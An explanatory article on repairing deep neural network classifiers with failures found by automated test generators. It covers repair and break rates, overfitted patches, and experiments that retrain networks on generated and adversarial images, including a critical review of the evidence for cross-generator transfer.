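# Repairing deep neural networks using failures found by automated testing

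## From a failing test to a changed network

Repairing a deep neural network means changing it after training so that it handles inputs on which it used to fail. Since about 2017, software engineers have built tools that search for such inputs automatically, much as older tools search for inputs that crash an ordinary program. These tools can find thousands of failures. There is less agreement on what developers should then do with those failures. Methods range from retraining the whole network to overwriting a dozen of its internal numbers.

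### Networks, weights and training

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph of a road sign, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Inside it the pixel values pass through layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and runs labelled examples through the network. A loss function scores each output with a number that is large when the network gives the right label little probability. Calculus then gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss, and training takes a small step that way, over and over:

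new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

This procedure lowers the average loss over the examples but does not guarantee a correct output for any particular input. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), a case study using a company's photographs of cars, assumes that a trained network never passes every test. In practice, developers intervene when a particular failure would have serious consequences.

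### How a test generator works

A test generator takes an input with a known correct label, alters it, and runs the network on the result. It then needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether the output is wrong. Ordinary software often has a specification that can serve as the oracle, but nobody has written a specification of what a stop sign looks like in pixels, and labelling new images by hand is slow and costly. One common rule is to keep the original label. A stop sign in slightly dimmer light is still a stop sign, so any other output counts as a failure. Another rule is to run several networks on the same image and flag disagreements. Either rule can be wrong. If the alteration makes the sign unreadable even to a person, the "failure" has a wrong label, and a repair that uses it will push the network towards a wrong answer.

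Generators differ mainly in how they choose the alteration. Coverage-guided generation adapts an idea from software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. For a network, testers count neurons or ranges of neuron activity instead. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the approach and describes the usual loop. The generator picks a starting image, changes it, and measures which parts of the network the new image activates. Images that increase coverage become starting points for further changes, until coverage hits a target or the computing budget runs out. The method depends on wider coverage exposing more errors, but the survey lists the relation between the two as an open problem.

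Gradient-based generation uses the same calculus as training, with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed and the pixels move, in the direction that raises the loss:

new pixel = old pixel + step size × (sign of the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel)

A gradient-based tool can flip a network's label with a change too small for a person to notice. A coverage-guided tool that dims and rotates photographs will therefore tend to find different failures, and there is no obvious reason why fixing one set should fix the other.

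### Whether a failing network contains a fault

A bug in ordinary code is a mistake that someone made at a particular place. If a programmer wrote "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", correcting that line corrects the output for every input that depends on the comparison. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit has no such line. Many weights contributed to the wrong output, the same weights contribute to thousands of right ones, and an automatic procedure set them all. The developer also expected some errors from the start. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which presents a tool that searches for new values for a few weights, calls it a philosophical question whether a misbehaving network contains a "fault" at all, and uses the word only for convenience.

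When programmers correct a line of code, they can usually explain why the program failed, and from that they can work out which other inputs the correction will affect. Changes to a network's weights mostly come without such an explanation, so developers have to measure their effect on other inputs.

Some networks perform badly because of mistakes people made in the training program, such as choosing an unsuitable activation function (the simple function inside each neuron) or too large a step size. Repairing that program means changing the architecture or the training settings, known as hyperparameters, and then retraining the network. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, collected such mistakes, some from questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow and some planted on purpose, and compared a dedicated repair tool and two hyperparameter optimisers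 with random search. With time for twenty training runs, random search closed a median 55% of the gap between the faulty version and the corrected one, compared with 55% and 45% for the optimisers and 18% for the repair tool. All of them failed on the larger models. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, later gave the same problems to GPT-4, now an old language model, which closed the whole gap at the median. They attribute this to how repetitive such coding mistakes are.

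Repairing the network itself usually means changing its weights and leaving its architecture alone. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair* separates data-centric methods, which train on data selected or augmented to address the failure, from model-centric methods, which alter the weights directly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025), which also compares some methods experimentally, groups them by how much of the network they work on: the whole model, a layer, or individual neurons. Sohn and colleagues do not expect new weights to help if the architecture is wrong for the task, a limit that does not apply to repairing the training program.

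### The inputs on which to judge a repair

Suppose a generator has found several hundred images on which a road-sign classifier fails, and a developer has used them to change its weights. Whether the repair worked depends on which images the developer tries next. Four groups matter:

- **The failures the repair saw.** These belong to the repair set, the inputs that the method was allowed to use. A method that cannot correct even these has not started. Success on them shows little else, since a large network can memorise a few hundred answers.
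- **Unseen failures of the same kind.** The same generator might have produced them from other photographs, or they might be other stop signs that the network also labels as 60 km/h limits. All inputs of one class that the network labels as one particular other class make up a misclassification type, and many evaluations define "the same kind" this way.
- **Failures found by another method.** If the repair used dimmed and rotated images, these could come from a gradient-based generator, or from a camera on a road. They bear most directly on safety, because the world does not draw its inputs from the developer's generator.
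- **Inputs that were already correct.** Every method that changes weights puts some of these at risk.

The last three groups have to come from a held-out set, meaning inputs that the developer did not use to make the repair or to choose between candidate repairs. The second requirement is easy to break. A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out images has used those images to choose the repair, so the score on them is too high.

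### Repair rate, break rate and negative flip rate

Sohn and colleagues score a repair with two fractions, and Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper from Amazon on replacing an old image classifier with a new one, supply another:

repair rate = failures that the repaired network handles correctly ÷ all failures in the group

break rate = formerly correct inputs that now fail ÷ all formerly correct inputs

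negative flip rate = formerly correct inputs that now fail ÷ all test inputs

The break rate and the negative flip rate count the same events, but the break rate divides by the number of inputs the old network got right and the negative flip rate divides by the number of all inputs. The negative flip rate therefore equals the break rate times the old network's accuracy. The repair rate is hard to interpret without knowing which failures it was measured on.

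In an invented example, a road-sign classifier labels 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs correctly. Of its 100 errors, 20 are stop signs labelled as 60 km/h limits. A developer repairs the network using 40 other failures of that type. The repaired network gets 38 of those 40 right, a repair rate of 95% on the repair set. It gets 12 of the 20 mislabelled held-out stop signs right (60%) and 5 of 50 failures from a gradient-based generator (10%). It also mislabels 27 of the 900 photographs that the original network labelled correctly, so the break rate is 27/900 = 3% and the negative flip rate is 27/1,000 = 2.7%.

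| Inputs | Count | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the repair set | 40 | 38 corrected (repair rate 95%) |
| Held-out failures of the same type | 20 | 12 corrected (repair rate 60%) |
| Failures from a gradient-based generator | 50 | 5 corrected (repair rate 10%) |
| Held-out inputs already correct | 900 | 27 broken (break rate 3%) |

If the other 80 errors stay as they were, accuracy on the 1,000 photographs falls from 90% to 88.5%. Even correcting all 20 stop signs would not have made up for the 27 losses. In general, accuracy rises only when the repair rate times the number of failures exceeds the break rate times the number of correct inputs. For a network that is right 90% of the time, the repair rate over all its failures must therefore be more than nine times the break rate for accuracy to rise. At 99% accuracy, it must be more than 99 times the break rate. Both measures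 are still in use. *RepTran* (2026), a paper on a method for repairing transformers (the architecture behind most language models, applied in this case to images), reports repair rates of up to 95.2% and break rates below 5.7%.

Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than confusing two parking signs, and Sohn and colleagues argue that some failures should be corrected even if overall accuracy falls. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which correct predictions the repair breaks, and a single break rate does not show this.

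Retraining itself also causes some breakage, whatever the developer adds to the data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy was right on 78.3% of the test images, but the two differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%, or a break rate of roughly 6.6%, with no gain in accuracy. A developer who retrains from scratch with some failures added should expect losses of this sort even if the added failures have no effect. Switching to a more accurate network also causes losses. When Yan and colleagues replaced the much older AlexNet with ResNet-152, errors fell steeply, but about 3% of the images still went from right to wrong.

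### Overfitted repairs

An overfitted repair corrects the failures used to produce it but not other failures of the same kind. The idea comes from automatic program repair, where tools edit ordinary source code until it passes a set of tests. For years, researchers often judged the patches by the same tests the tools had used to produce them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) checked patches against tests the tools had not used.

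A study of automated program repair used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the task description and one that a tool generated by analysing a model solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, worked from the instructor's tests, and each found a patch for somewhat under 60% of the programs that failed at least one of them. Every patch passed all the tests used to produce it, but the median patch passed only 75% of the other suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to make it worse than better. This is a concern for network repair because a trained network is usually right on most inputs before it is repaired. The students' own corrections also overfitted and were not significantly better than the tools' patches.

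One of the programs, which should return the middle of three numbers, shows how this happens. It failed on inputs such as (8, 2, 6). GenProg, working this time from the six generated tests, produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That gives the right answer for (2, 0, 1), the one test that had failed. No other test in the suite has a second number smaller than the first, so the patch passed all six. But for (6, 2, 8) it returns 8 instead of 6. The patched program failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the original.

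Larger programs have the same problem. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four tools on 357 defects from real Java projects. Fewer than half of each tool's patches passed every test in an independent suite, and only 13.8% of the weakest tool's patches did. Patches typically broke more behaviour than they repaired. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites earlier measurements in which 73% to 81% of patches for C programs overfitted, and attributes the overfitting to incomplete tests.

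In program repair, "overfitting" can mean that a fix is too narrow or that it breaks behaviour that used to work. Distinguishing the two is useful for networks, because the repair rate on unseen failures measures how well a fix generalises, while the break rate measures how much working behaviour it damages.

The origin of the tests also affected patch quality. In the student programs, patches built from the instructor's tests did much better on the generated suite than patches built from generated tests did on the instructor's. Motwani and colleagues also found that human-written tests led to better patches in most cases. A developer who repairs a network using a test generator's output relies entirely on generated tests.

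## Retraining on generated inputs

The most direct way to use generated failures is to train on them. A developer adds the failures to the original training images, retrains the network and measures what changed. Papers on new test generators often include this experiment to show that the failures have a use beyond being counted. Every step involves a choice, and several common choices make the repair look better than it is.

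### The loop and its choices

The loop starts with seeds, existing inputs that the network handles correctly. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used a coverage-guided generator to change the light in seed images or add fog, rain and blur, and kept the altered images that the network misclassified. Their seeds were the test set images, a common choice because these have labels and the network has not trained on them. But a developer who retrains on the altered copies no longer has a test set that is independent of the training data.

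Each failure then needs a label. Most generators copy the seed's label. Some developers instead take a vote among several networks, use a simulator that records what it has drawn, or ask people to label the images.

The next choice is how to mix the new images with the old. Guo and colleagues found two approaches in the literature. Some researchers train on the generated inputs alone, which is quick but risks catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Others add the generated inputs to the original training set, in very different proportions. *DeepXplore* (2017), one of the first papers on generating tests for neural networks, added 100 failures to 60,000 images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) added up to 900 generated images to 2,975 original ones, making almost a quarter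 of the enlarged set generated. Any effect of adding one image in 600 is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs, while a network trained on a set that is one-quarter generated may adapt to the generator's style of image.

Retraining can start from new random weights or from the existing ones. A new random start changes many predictions for reasons unrelated to the added images, as Yan and colleagues showed with two copies of ResNet-152. Starting from the existing weights avoids this, but the extra training can itself raise the network's score. When Attaoui and colleagues trained a road-scene network for 100 more epochs (passes through the training data) without adding any images, its median score on real photographs rose from 0.82 to 0.84. A comparison of scores before and after retraining on failures would include this kind of gain, even though the failures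 didn't cause it.

The last choice is which inputs to measure on. Across four image datasets, Vekariya and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy on held-out images from the same generator by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test set by 0.37 points, or 2.35 in the worst case. The generator keeps only images that the original network gets wrong, so that network's accuracy starts at or near zero, and the gain is roughly a repair rate on unseen failures of the same kind. That rate will be too high if altered copies of one photograph appear in both the training and held-out sets, because having seen the photograph can help the network. The small loss on the test set is harder to trust, because the test images were the generator's seeds and the retrained networks had seen altered copies of many of them. The loss is also a net figure, in which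 newly correct images offset newly misclassified ones, so the break rate could be higher.

Retraining usually improves a network more on generated images than on ordinary ones. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents an image generator that combines a diffusion model with a language model, and reports results on both kinds of image for a network that labels the pixels of driving scenes. Retraining raised the network's score from 72.45% to 80.32% on generated scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original test scenes. The score for pedestrians rose from 38% to 62%, while scores for roads and vehicles fell slightly.

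### The first experiments: DeepXplore and DeepTest

In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues took several networks trained for the same task and used gradients to alter images until the networks disagreed about them, while also activating neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. They then added 100 of these failures to the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and retrained three small classifiers, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, for five epochs. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial images, which were altered by a standard gradient-based attack. The average gain in accuracy was 1–3% larger with DeepXplore's failures.

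The paper does not identify the inputs behind that figure. They are unlikely to be the ordinary MNIST test images, since the three networks already scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on those and none could gain more than 1.7 points. If the inputs came from DeepXplore, the networks trained on DeepXplore's images had an unfair advantage over the other two groups.

The labels for the generated inputs came from a majority vote among the networks. Voting avoids manual labelling and does not require the alteration to preserve the input's content. But when two of three networks make the same mistake, the vote produces a wrong label, and retraining pushes the third network towards that mistake.

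*DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool for testing networks that steer cars. The tool alters road images with blur, rotation, fog, rain and similar effects, and reports a failure when the steering angle changes too much. For the retraining experiment, its developers made foggy and rainy versions of images from one recording in a public driving dataset. They retrained a steering network called Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the new images, then tested it on the other 34% and on the originals of those images.

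The mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in artificial fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in artificial rain. On unaltered images it barely changed, from 0.10 to 0.09. These gains were measured on held-out images, but those images had the same artificial weather as the training images and came from the same recording, where neighbouring frames look much alike. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports the objection that filters of this kind cannot simulate complex weather. The developers added a random sample of the altered images to the training set, whether or not Epoch had steered wrongly on them, so the result reflects training with fog and rain in general rather than training on failures.

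### When the label no longer fits the image

Copying the seed's label to a generated input is correct only if the alteration hasn't changed what the input shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested whether this holds for five generators, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A grey smear, for example, is not a valid digit. A valid input can still have the wrong label, as when a "1" gains a long bar at the top and becomes a "7" but keeps the label "1".

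The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. All five generators could produce valid inputs but did not always preserve the label. Some later evaluations, such as *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), have people check that an image is valid and preserves the label before counting it as a useful failure.

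Wrong labels are more common among failures than among generated images in general, because the generator selects images for which the network's output differs from the label. Suppose a generator alters 10,000 images and ruins or changes the content of 100 of them. The network misclassifies 4% of the 9,900 intact images, which gives 396 genuine failures. For the other 100, nearly any sensible output differs from the inherited label, so the oracle counts them all as failures too. Wrong labels then make up 1% of the generated images but 100 of the 496 failures, or about 20%. If the network misclassified only 1% of the intact images, about half of the failures would have a wrong label, so developers need to check failures more carefully when the network is more accurate.

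Rotating a road image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so DeepTest excluded alterations that raised the network's average error too much. In a manual check of about 6,300 reported failures, DeepTest counted 130 as false alarms, though it calls this check subjective.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, studied how such labels affect retraining. Their generator, DEEPWALK, uses a generative model that describes an image of a given class with 120 numbers, and it changes those numbers rather than editing pixels directly. A standing dog may lie down or face the other way, but it should remain a dog. Yuan and colleagues compared DEEPWALK with four earlier tools by retraining ResNet50, a common image classifier, on each tool's failures and measuring its accuracy on the test set. They used one version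 trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and one trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). All the tools drew their seeds from the training images, so no test images were used to generate the retraining data.

| Failures added | CIFAR-10: number | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: number | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | – | 93.77% | – | 76.15% |
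| DEEPWALK, all | 4,073 | 94.07% | 19,679 | 83.28% |
| DEEPWALK, random subset | 2,000 | 93.96% | 7,000 | 80.75% |
| DeepHunter | 2,011 | 93.86% | 7,455 | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 40 | 93.83% | 783 | 78.32% |
| DeepSmart | 283 | 93.73% | 3,963 | 72.90% |
| DeepTest | 697 | 93.24% | 614 | 72.16% |

Retraining on failures found by DeepSmart and DeepTest made the network worse. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to generated images that no longer matched their labels. DeepSmart changes one region of an image at a time and can break up the object in it. DeepTest, in the configuration they used, could apply several geometric distortions to the same image until the object was hard to recognise.

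This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Yuan and colleagues did not check the labels by eye. They relied on two automatic scores of how closely the altered images resemble the originals, and both scores rate DeepSmart's images above DeepHunter's, although only DeepSmart's lowered accuracy. They also did not retrain a network without any failures for comparison. On ImageNet, accuracy fell four points after retraining with 614 images from DeepTest and rose two points with 783 from TensorFuzz, which are large changes for so few images. The ImageNet network was pretrained and came from a software library, and further training with different settings could have raised or lowered its accuracy. The fairest comparison in the table is between DEEPWALK's subset and DeepHunter's images, because Yuan and colleagues used the same number of each. On ImageNet, accuracy rose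 4.6 points with DEEPWALK's subset and 2.7 points with DeepHunter's images.

### Measuring on real photographs

Attaoui and colleagues tested whether failures found in a simulator can improve a network on real photographs. Their generator, DESIGNATE, moves a virtual car around a simulated town. For each position, the simulator supplies a map of which pixels belong to cars, road, buildings and so on, which serves as the label. Simulated streets look artificial, so DESIGNATE passes the map to a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. This GAN was trained on photographs of European streets, and it turns the map into a picture of such a street. A genetic algorithm searches for positions where the tested network does badly and the scene differs from those already found.

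The label can be wrong here too, for example when the GAN leaves out a car that is on the map. DESIGNATE therefore discards an image if the network does much worse on it than on the plain simulator version. This rule is crude and may discard some genuine failures, but it needs no human labour.

The tested network, DeepLabV3, assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class. Attaoui and colleagues scored it by how well it outlined cars:

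car score = pixels that are car in both the output and the label ÷ pixels that are car in either

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the network found no part of any car. The researchers added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 training photographs of Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, and trained the network for 100 epochs. They repeated this ten times for each source of images and measured the results on 500 real Cityscapes photographs. In a second experiment, they tested a network for Mars rovers on 966 images from AI4Mars, a dataset of Martian terrain, and averaged the score over all terrain classes.

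| Images added to the training data | Cityscapes, median score | AI4Mars, median score |
|---|---|---|
| None, no further training | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, 100 more epochs | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random scenes, made realistic by the GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DESIGNATE without the search for variety | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The street network improved most on the photographs it had handled worst. Before retraining, it scored 0.00 on the bottom 5% of photographs. Retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised that score to 0.34, while retraining on any other set of images left it at zero. This matters more for safety than the median score does, because missing a car altogether is more dangerous than getting its outline slightly wrong.

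Attaoui and colleagues conclude that realistic images are better for retraining than simulator images. Results from their own search, DESIGNATE, support this. Retraining reached 0.90 on streets when a GAN made the simulator images more realistic and 0.86 when it didn't, and the corresponding figures on Mars were 0.53 and 0.46. The GAN made no useful difference with DeepJanus, an older generator that looks for pairs of similar scenes of which the network fails on only one. DeepJanus reached 0.87 without the GAN and 0.86 with it on streets, and 0.50 either way on Mars. The evidence for realistic images is strongest for DESIGNATE on Mars, where the simulator was crude. Without the GAN, the search found images on which the network did very badly, but many of them were hard only because they looked wrong. Retraining on them was no better than training for 100 more epochs on the original data.

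The street experiment also included TACTIC, which uses a different GAN to change the weather in real photographs. Its rain and daytime-snow images had a median score of only 0.10, so they seemed to be excellent failures judging by scores alone. But Attaoui and colleagues saw no cars in them, although the labels still marked where the cars had been. Retraining on TACTIC's images gave a median of 0.84, the same as further training without new images. This was despite TACTIC's advantage of having altered 220 photographs from the test set.

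On Mars, further training made the network worse on images it used to handle well, a loss that the medians don't show. The original network scored at least 0.77 on the best quarter of the test images. This threshold fell to 0.69 after retraining on DESIGNATE's images, and to 0.63 after more epochs on the original data alone. The generated images therefore made up for only part of the loss.

*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) extends DESIGNATE to simulators that cannot supply labels. Many space simulators, for example, draw a landscape without recording which pixels are rock and which are sand. The paper's tool, ORBIT, searches for likely failures by checking whether the network's outputs are consistent. In the best version, it mirrors an image and compares the network's output for the mirrored image with the mirrored output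 for the original. If the two differ, at least one must be wrong. A developer still has to label the selected images by hand before retraining on them, but Attaoui and Pastore argue that this costs less than collecting and labelling images from the field.

On the same Mars network, the versions of ORBIT reached median scores of 0.49 to 0.51, compared with 0.49 for random scenes and 0.53 for DESIGNATE. It made little difference whether the GAN used label maps or the simulator's pictures directly. Attaoui and Pastore put more weight on the worst cases. The score at the bottom 5% of images was about 0.20 with ORBIT and 0.11 with random scenes, and they suggest that a rise of this size may eliminate most critical failures. But training for 100 more epochs without new images had already raised this score from 0.01 to 0.17, so ORBIT's contribution was small.

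### When retraining is only data augmentation

Training on altered copies of existing images is called data augmentation. It is a routine way to improve a classifier and needs no test generator. Retraining on generated failures adds one thing to it, the selection of images that the network gets wrong. That selection is the expensive part, because the generator has to run the network on every candidate and discard most of them. To learn whether it was worth the effort, a developer can train further copies of the network for equally long on other data:

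- **The original data alone.** Any gain comes from further training.
- **The original data plus random images from the same generator.** These should match the failures in number and in how the developer checked their labels. Any additional gain comes from having new images of that kind.
- **The original data plus generated images that the network already handled correctly.** If these help as much as the failures do, it did not matter that the network failed.

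Few experiments include all of these. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which presents a generator called ARGUS, uses a different control, moving 1,000 ordinary test images into the training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after retraining fluctuated between 85.24% and 85.72%, without the noticeable improvement seen with ARGUS's failures. However, the two sets differ in two ways, because ARGUS's images are both generated and misclassified, while the test images are real and the network gets most of them right. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) compares ways of choosing adversarial images for retraining, and choosing at random sometimes produced the largest gain.

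DESIGNATE's experiments come closest to an answer. On Cityscapes, the median rose by 0.08. Further training accounts for about 0.02 of this, random realistic scenes for another 0.01, and the search for the remaining 0.05. The search looked for scenes that the network handled badly and that differed from each other. When Attaoui and colleagues removed the second aim, the search found even harder images, with an average score of 0.48 instead of 0.54. But retraining on them gave a median of only 0.86, barely better than random scenes. The Mars network showed the same pattern, which suggests that difficult images help very little without variety. Attaoui and colleagues did not test retraining on very different scenes that the network already handled well, so most of DESIGNATE's advantage could come from the variety of its images.

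## Whether retraining fixes failures found by a different method

Few developers have a large set of labelled real photographs to test a repair on, but they can easily use a second test generator instead. They retrain the network on failures from generator A, then test it on failures from generator B, which alters images or searches for failures differently. A high repair rate on B's failures would suggest that the network learned more than how to handle A's alterations.

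### Why new failures from the same generator are weak evidence

Suppose generator A dims and rotates photographs. Its new failures may come from photographs the network has never seen, but they will also be dim and rotated. A network can pass a test on these failures by learning to handle those two changes and still do as badly as before in fog.

Testing a network on the same failures used to retrain it is weak evidence that retraining worked, since the network may have memorised the answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, call such a retest "not very meaningful" and measure retrained networks on a separate set of failures instead.

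A generator can also find no failures in a network that still has many. Wang and colleagues tried three generators on a CIFAR-10 classifier that its developers had trained entirely on adversarial images. ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, and RobOT, which looks for inputs with particular loss values, found no failures in five hours. They still found none when given 24 hours and allowed to make changes twice as large. CLOVER, which Wang and colleagues introduced, found more than 5,000 in five hours. In an earlier evaluation, the best network trained this way was only 50.6% accurate under a standard gradient-based attack.

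Developers can replay failures that generator B found in the original network, or they can run B again on the repaired one. Replaying takes less computation but tends to overstate how well the repair worked, especially if B is gradient-based. A gradient-based generator adjusts each image to exploit a particular set of weights, and any retraining changes those weights. Some of the old images will then stop causing failures, even if B could find new ones just as easily. Developers can measure how much of the apparent repair comes from this effect by replaying the same failures on a copy of the network that was retrained for equally long without any failures in its training data.

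### DeepHunter against gradient-based attacks

The best-known cross-generator experiment is in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), by Shenao Yan, Guanhong Tao and colleagues. They compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator that applies random alterations such as rotation and blur, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient-based attack that takes many small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Retraining with PGD made networks more accurate on PGD's images, but it did little for their accuracy on DeepHunter's images and sometimes lowered it.

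Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They kept the three original datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street) and added EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. Their networks ranged from about 3,000 weights to 34 million. They added the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step where PGD takes many.

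Each comparison is reported with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated images that the network gets wrong | Higher for FGSM and PGD than for DeepHunter | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after retraining with either kind of generator | Lower than before | 0.002 |
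| Accuracy on DeepHunter's images after retraining with FGSM or PGD | Lower than before | 0.024 |
| Retraining on failures that raise coverage, compared with failures that do not | No significant advantage on any of 11 measures | 0.079 to 0.487 |

The third row shows that training a network to resist gradient-based attacks made it worse, on the whole, at handling images generated by DeepHunter, a coverage-guided testing tool. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training cannot repair the failures that coverage-guided testing finds.

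The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because DeepHunter's images include some that the original network already handled correctly. A change in accuracy therefore combines repairs with new failures. As in the earlier road-sign example, accuracy can fall even when retraining corrects many failures. Yang and colleagues do not report the repair rate and the break rate separately, and they give p-values without the sizes of the accuracy losses.

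The second row shows that retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary images. This general loss could explain part of the loss on DeepHunter's images, since a slightly blurred or brightened photograph is still close to an ordinary one. If so, retraining with more of the original data might help. If the failures found by the two methods are instead unrelated, the developer needs to retrain on both kinds.

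The evidence for the opposite direction is weaker. Yang and colleagues state in their introduction that retraining on DeepHunter's images does not repair failures found by gradient-based methods, but they report no statistical test of this. In their survey, Guo and colleagues repeat the claim for both directions without noting this difference in evidence.

Yang and colleagues also used different retraining procedures for the two kinds of images. For DeepHunter, they altered the training images once and added all the results to the training set, whether or not the network had failed on them. For FGSM and PGD, they used adversarial training, which creates new attack images as the network learns. A fairer comparison would have both methods generate new images as the network changes.

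### Whether the two methods find different defects

Shenao Yan and colleagues attributed the poor transfer to the fact that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images while PGD can only adjust pixel values, so a network trained on PGD's images never learns about rotation. To test this, Yang and colleagues split DeepHunter into two versions, one that could change only brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixel values, and another that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur images.

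If the explanation were right, retraining with FGSM or PGD should help more against the pixel version, because its alterations are more like those FGSM and PGD make. Yang and colleagues found no such advantage. They infer that coverage-guided and gradient-based methods find different defects even when both use the same image operations.

The lack of a significant advantage only weakly supports this inference. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but it may be equally compatible with a useful one. Yang and colleagues list 13 trained networks. If gradient-based retraining had helped more against the pixel version in nine of them, a one-sided test that counts only the direction of each difference would give a non-significant p-value of about 0.13. To show that the two versions respond alike, the researchers would need to report a range for the difference and show that even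 its largest plausible value is small. They report neither a range nor a p-value for this comparison. They do report a p-value of 0.45 for a related comparison, in which the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they made the original networks fail.

The operations also differed. Adding noise changes pixel values at random, whereas an attack changes each pixel in a direction chosen to raise the loss. A change in overall brightness shifts all the pixels together, possibly by more than the attack is allowed to change any one of them. On CIFAR-10, for example, Yang and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

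The experiment weakens the idea that rotation and blur alone explain the poor transfer, because the pixel version's failures were not clearly easier to repair. But it cannot show that the two methods find separate kinds of defect. To show that, researchers would need to identify the failures that each kind of retraining corrects and measure how much they overlap.

### Whether coverage identifies useful failures

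Yang and colleagues found no significant difference, on any of 11 measures, between retraining on failures that raised coverage and retraining on failures that did not. They compared the two over repeated cycles of generating images and retraining, and most of the measures concern how easily and how convincingly adversarial images fool the network. Several p-values were near 0.1, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from choosing failures that raise coverage. Such failures might help more because they activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not.

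Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied the question on a larger scale. They trained 25 seed networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each with three methods: one that changes only the most influential pixels, one that looks for a very small change that flips the label, and FGSM. They then retrained each seed network three times, adding the images from a different attack each time, which gave 75 retrained networks. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

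Dong and colleagues calculated 25 metrics, eight of them for coverage. They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score rather than by counting new failures. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score estimates how small a change could flip a label. Neither depends on a particular attack, so they don't favour the generator used for retraining, but both are indirect. To save time, they calculated CLEVER from only 50 images for some of the larger networks.

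They then compared coverage and robustness with a rank correlation, which takes the networks two at a time:

rank correlation = (pairs ranked the same way by both measures − pairs ranked in opposite ways) ÷ all pairs

A rank correlation of 1 means the measures always agree on which network ranks higher, and a value near 0 means the two rankings are almost unrelated. Larger gains in coverage were not associated with larger gains in robustness after retraining. The only significant correlation was a negative one between one coverage measure and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

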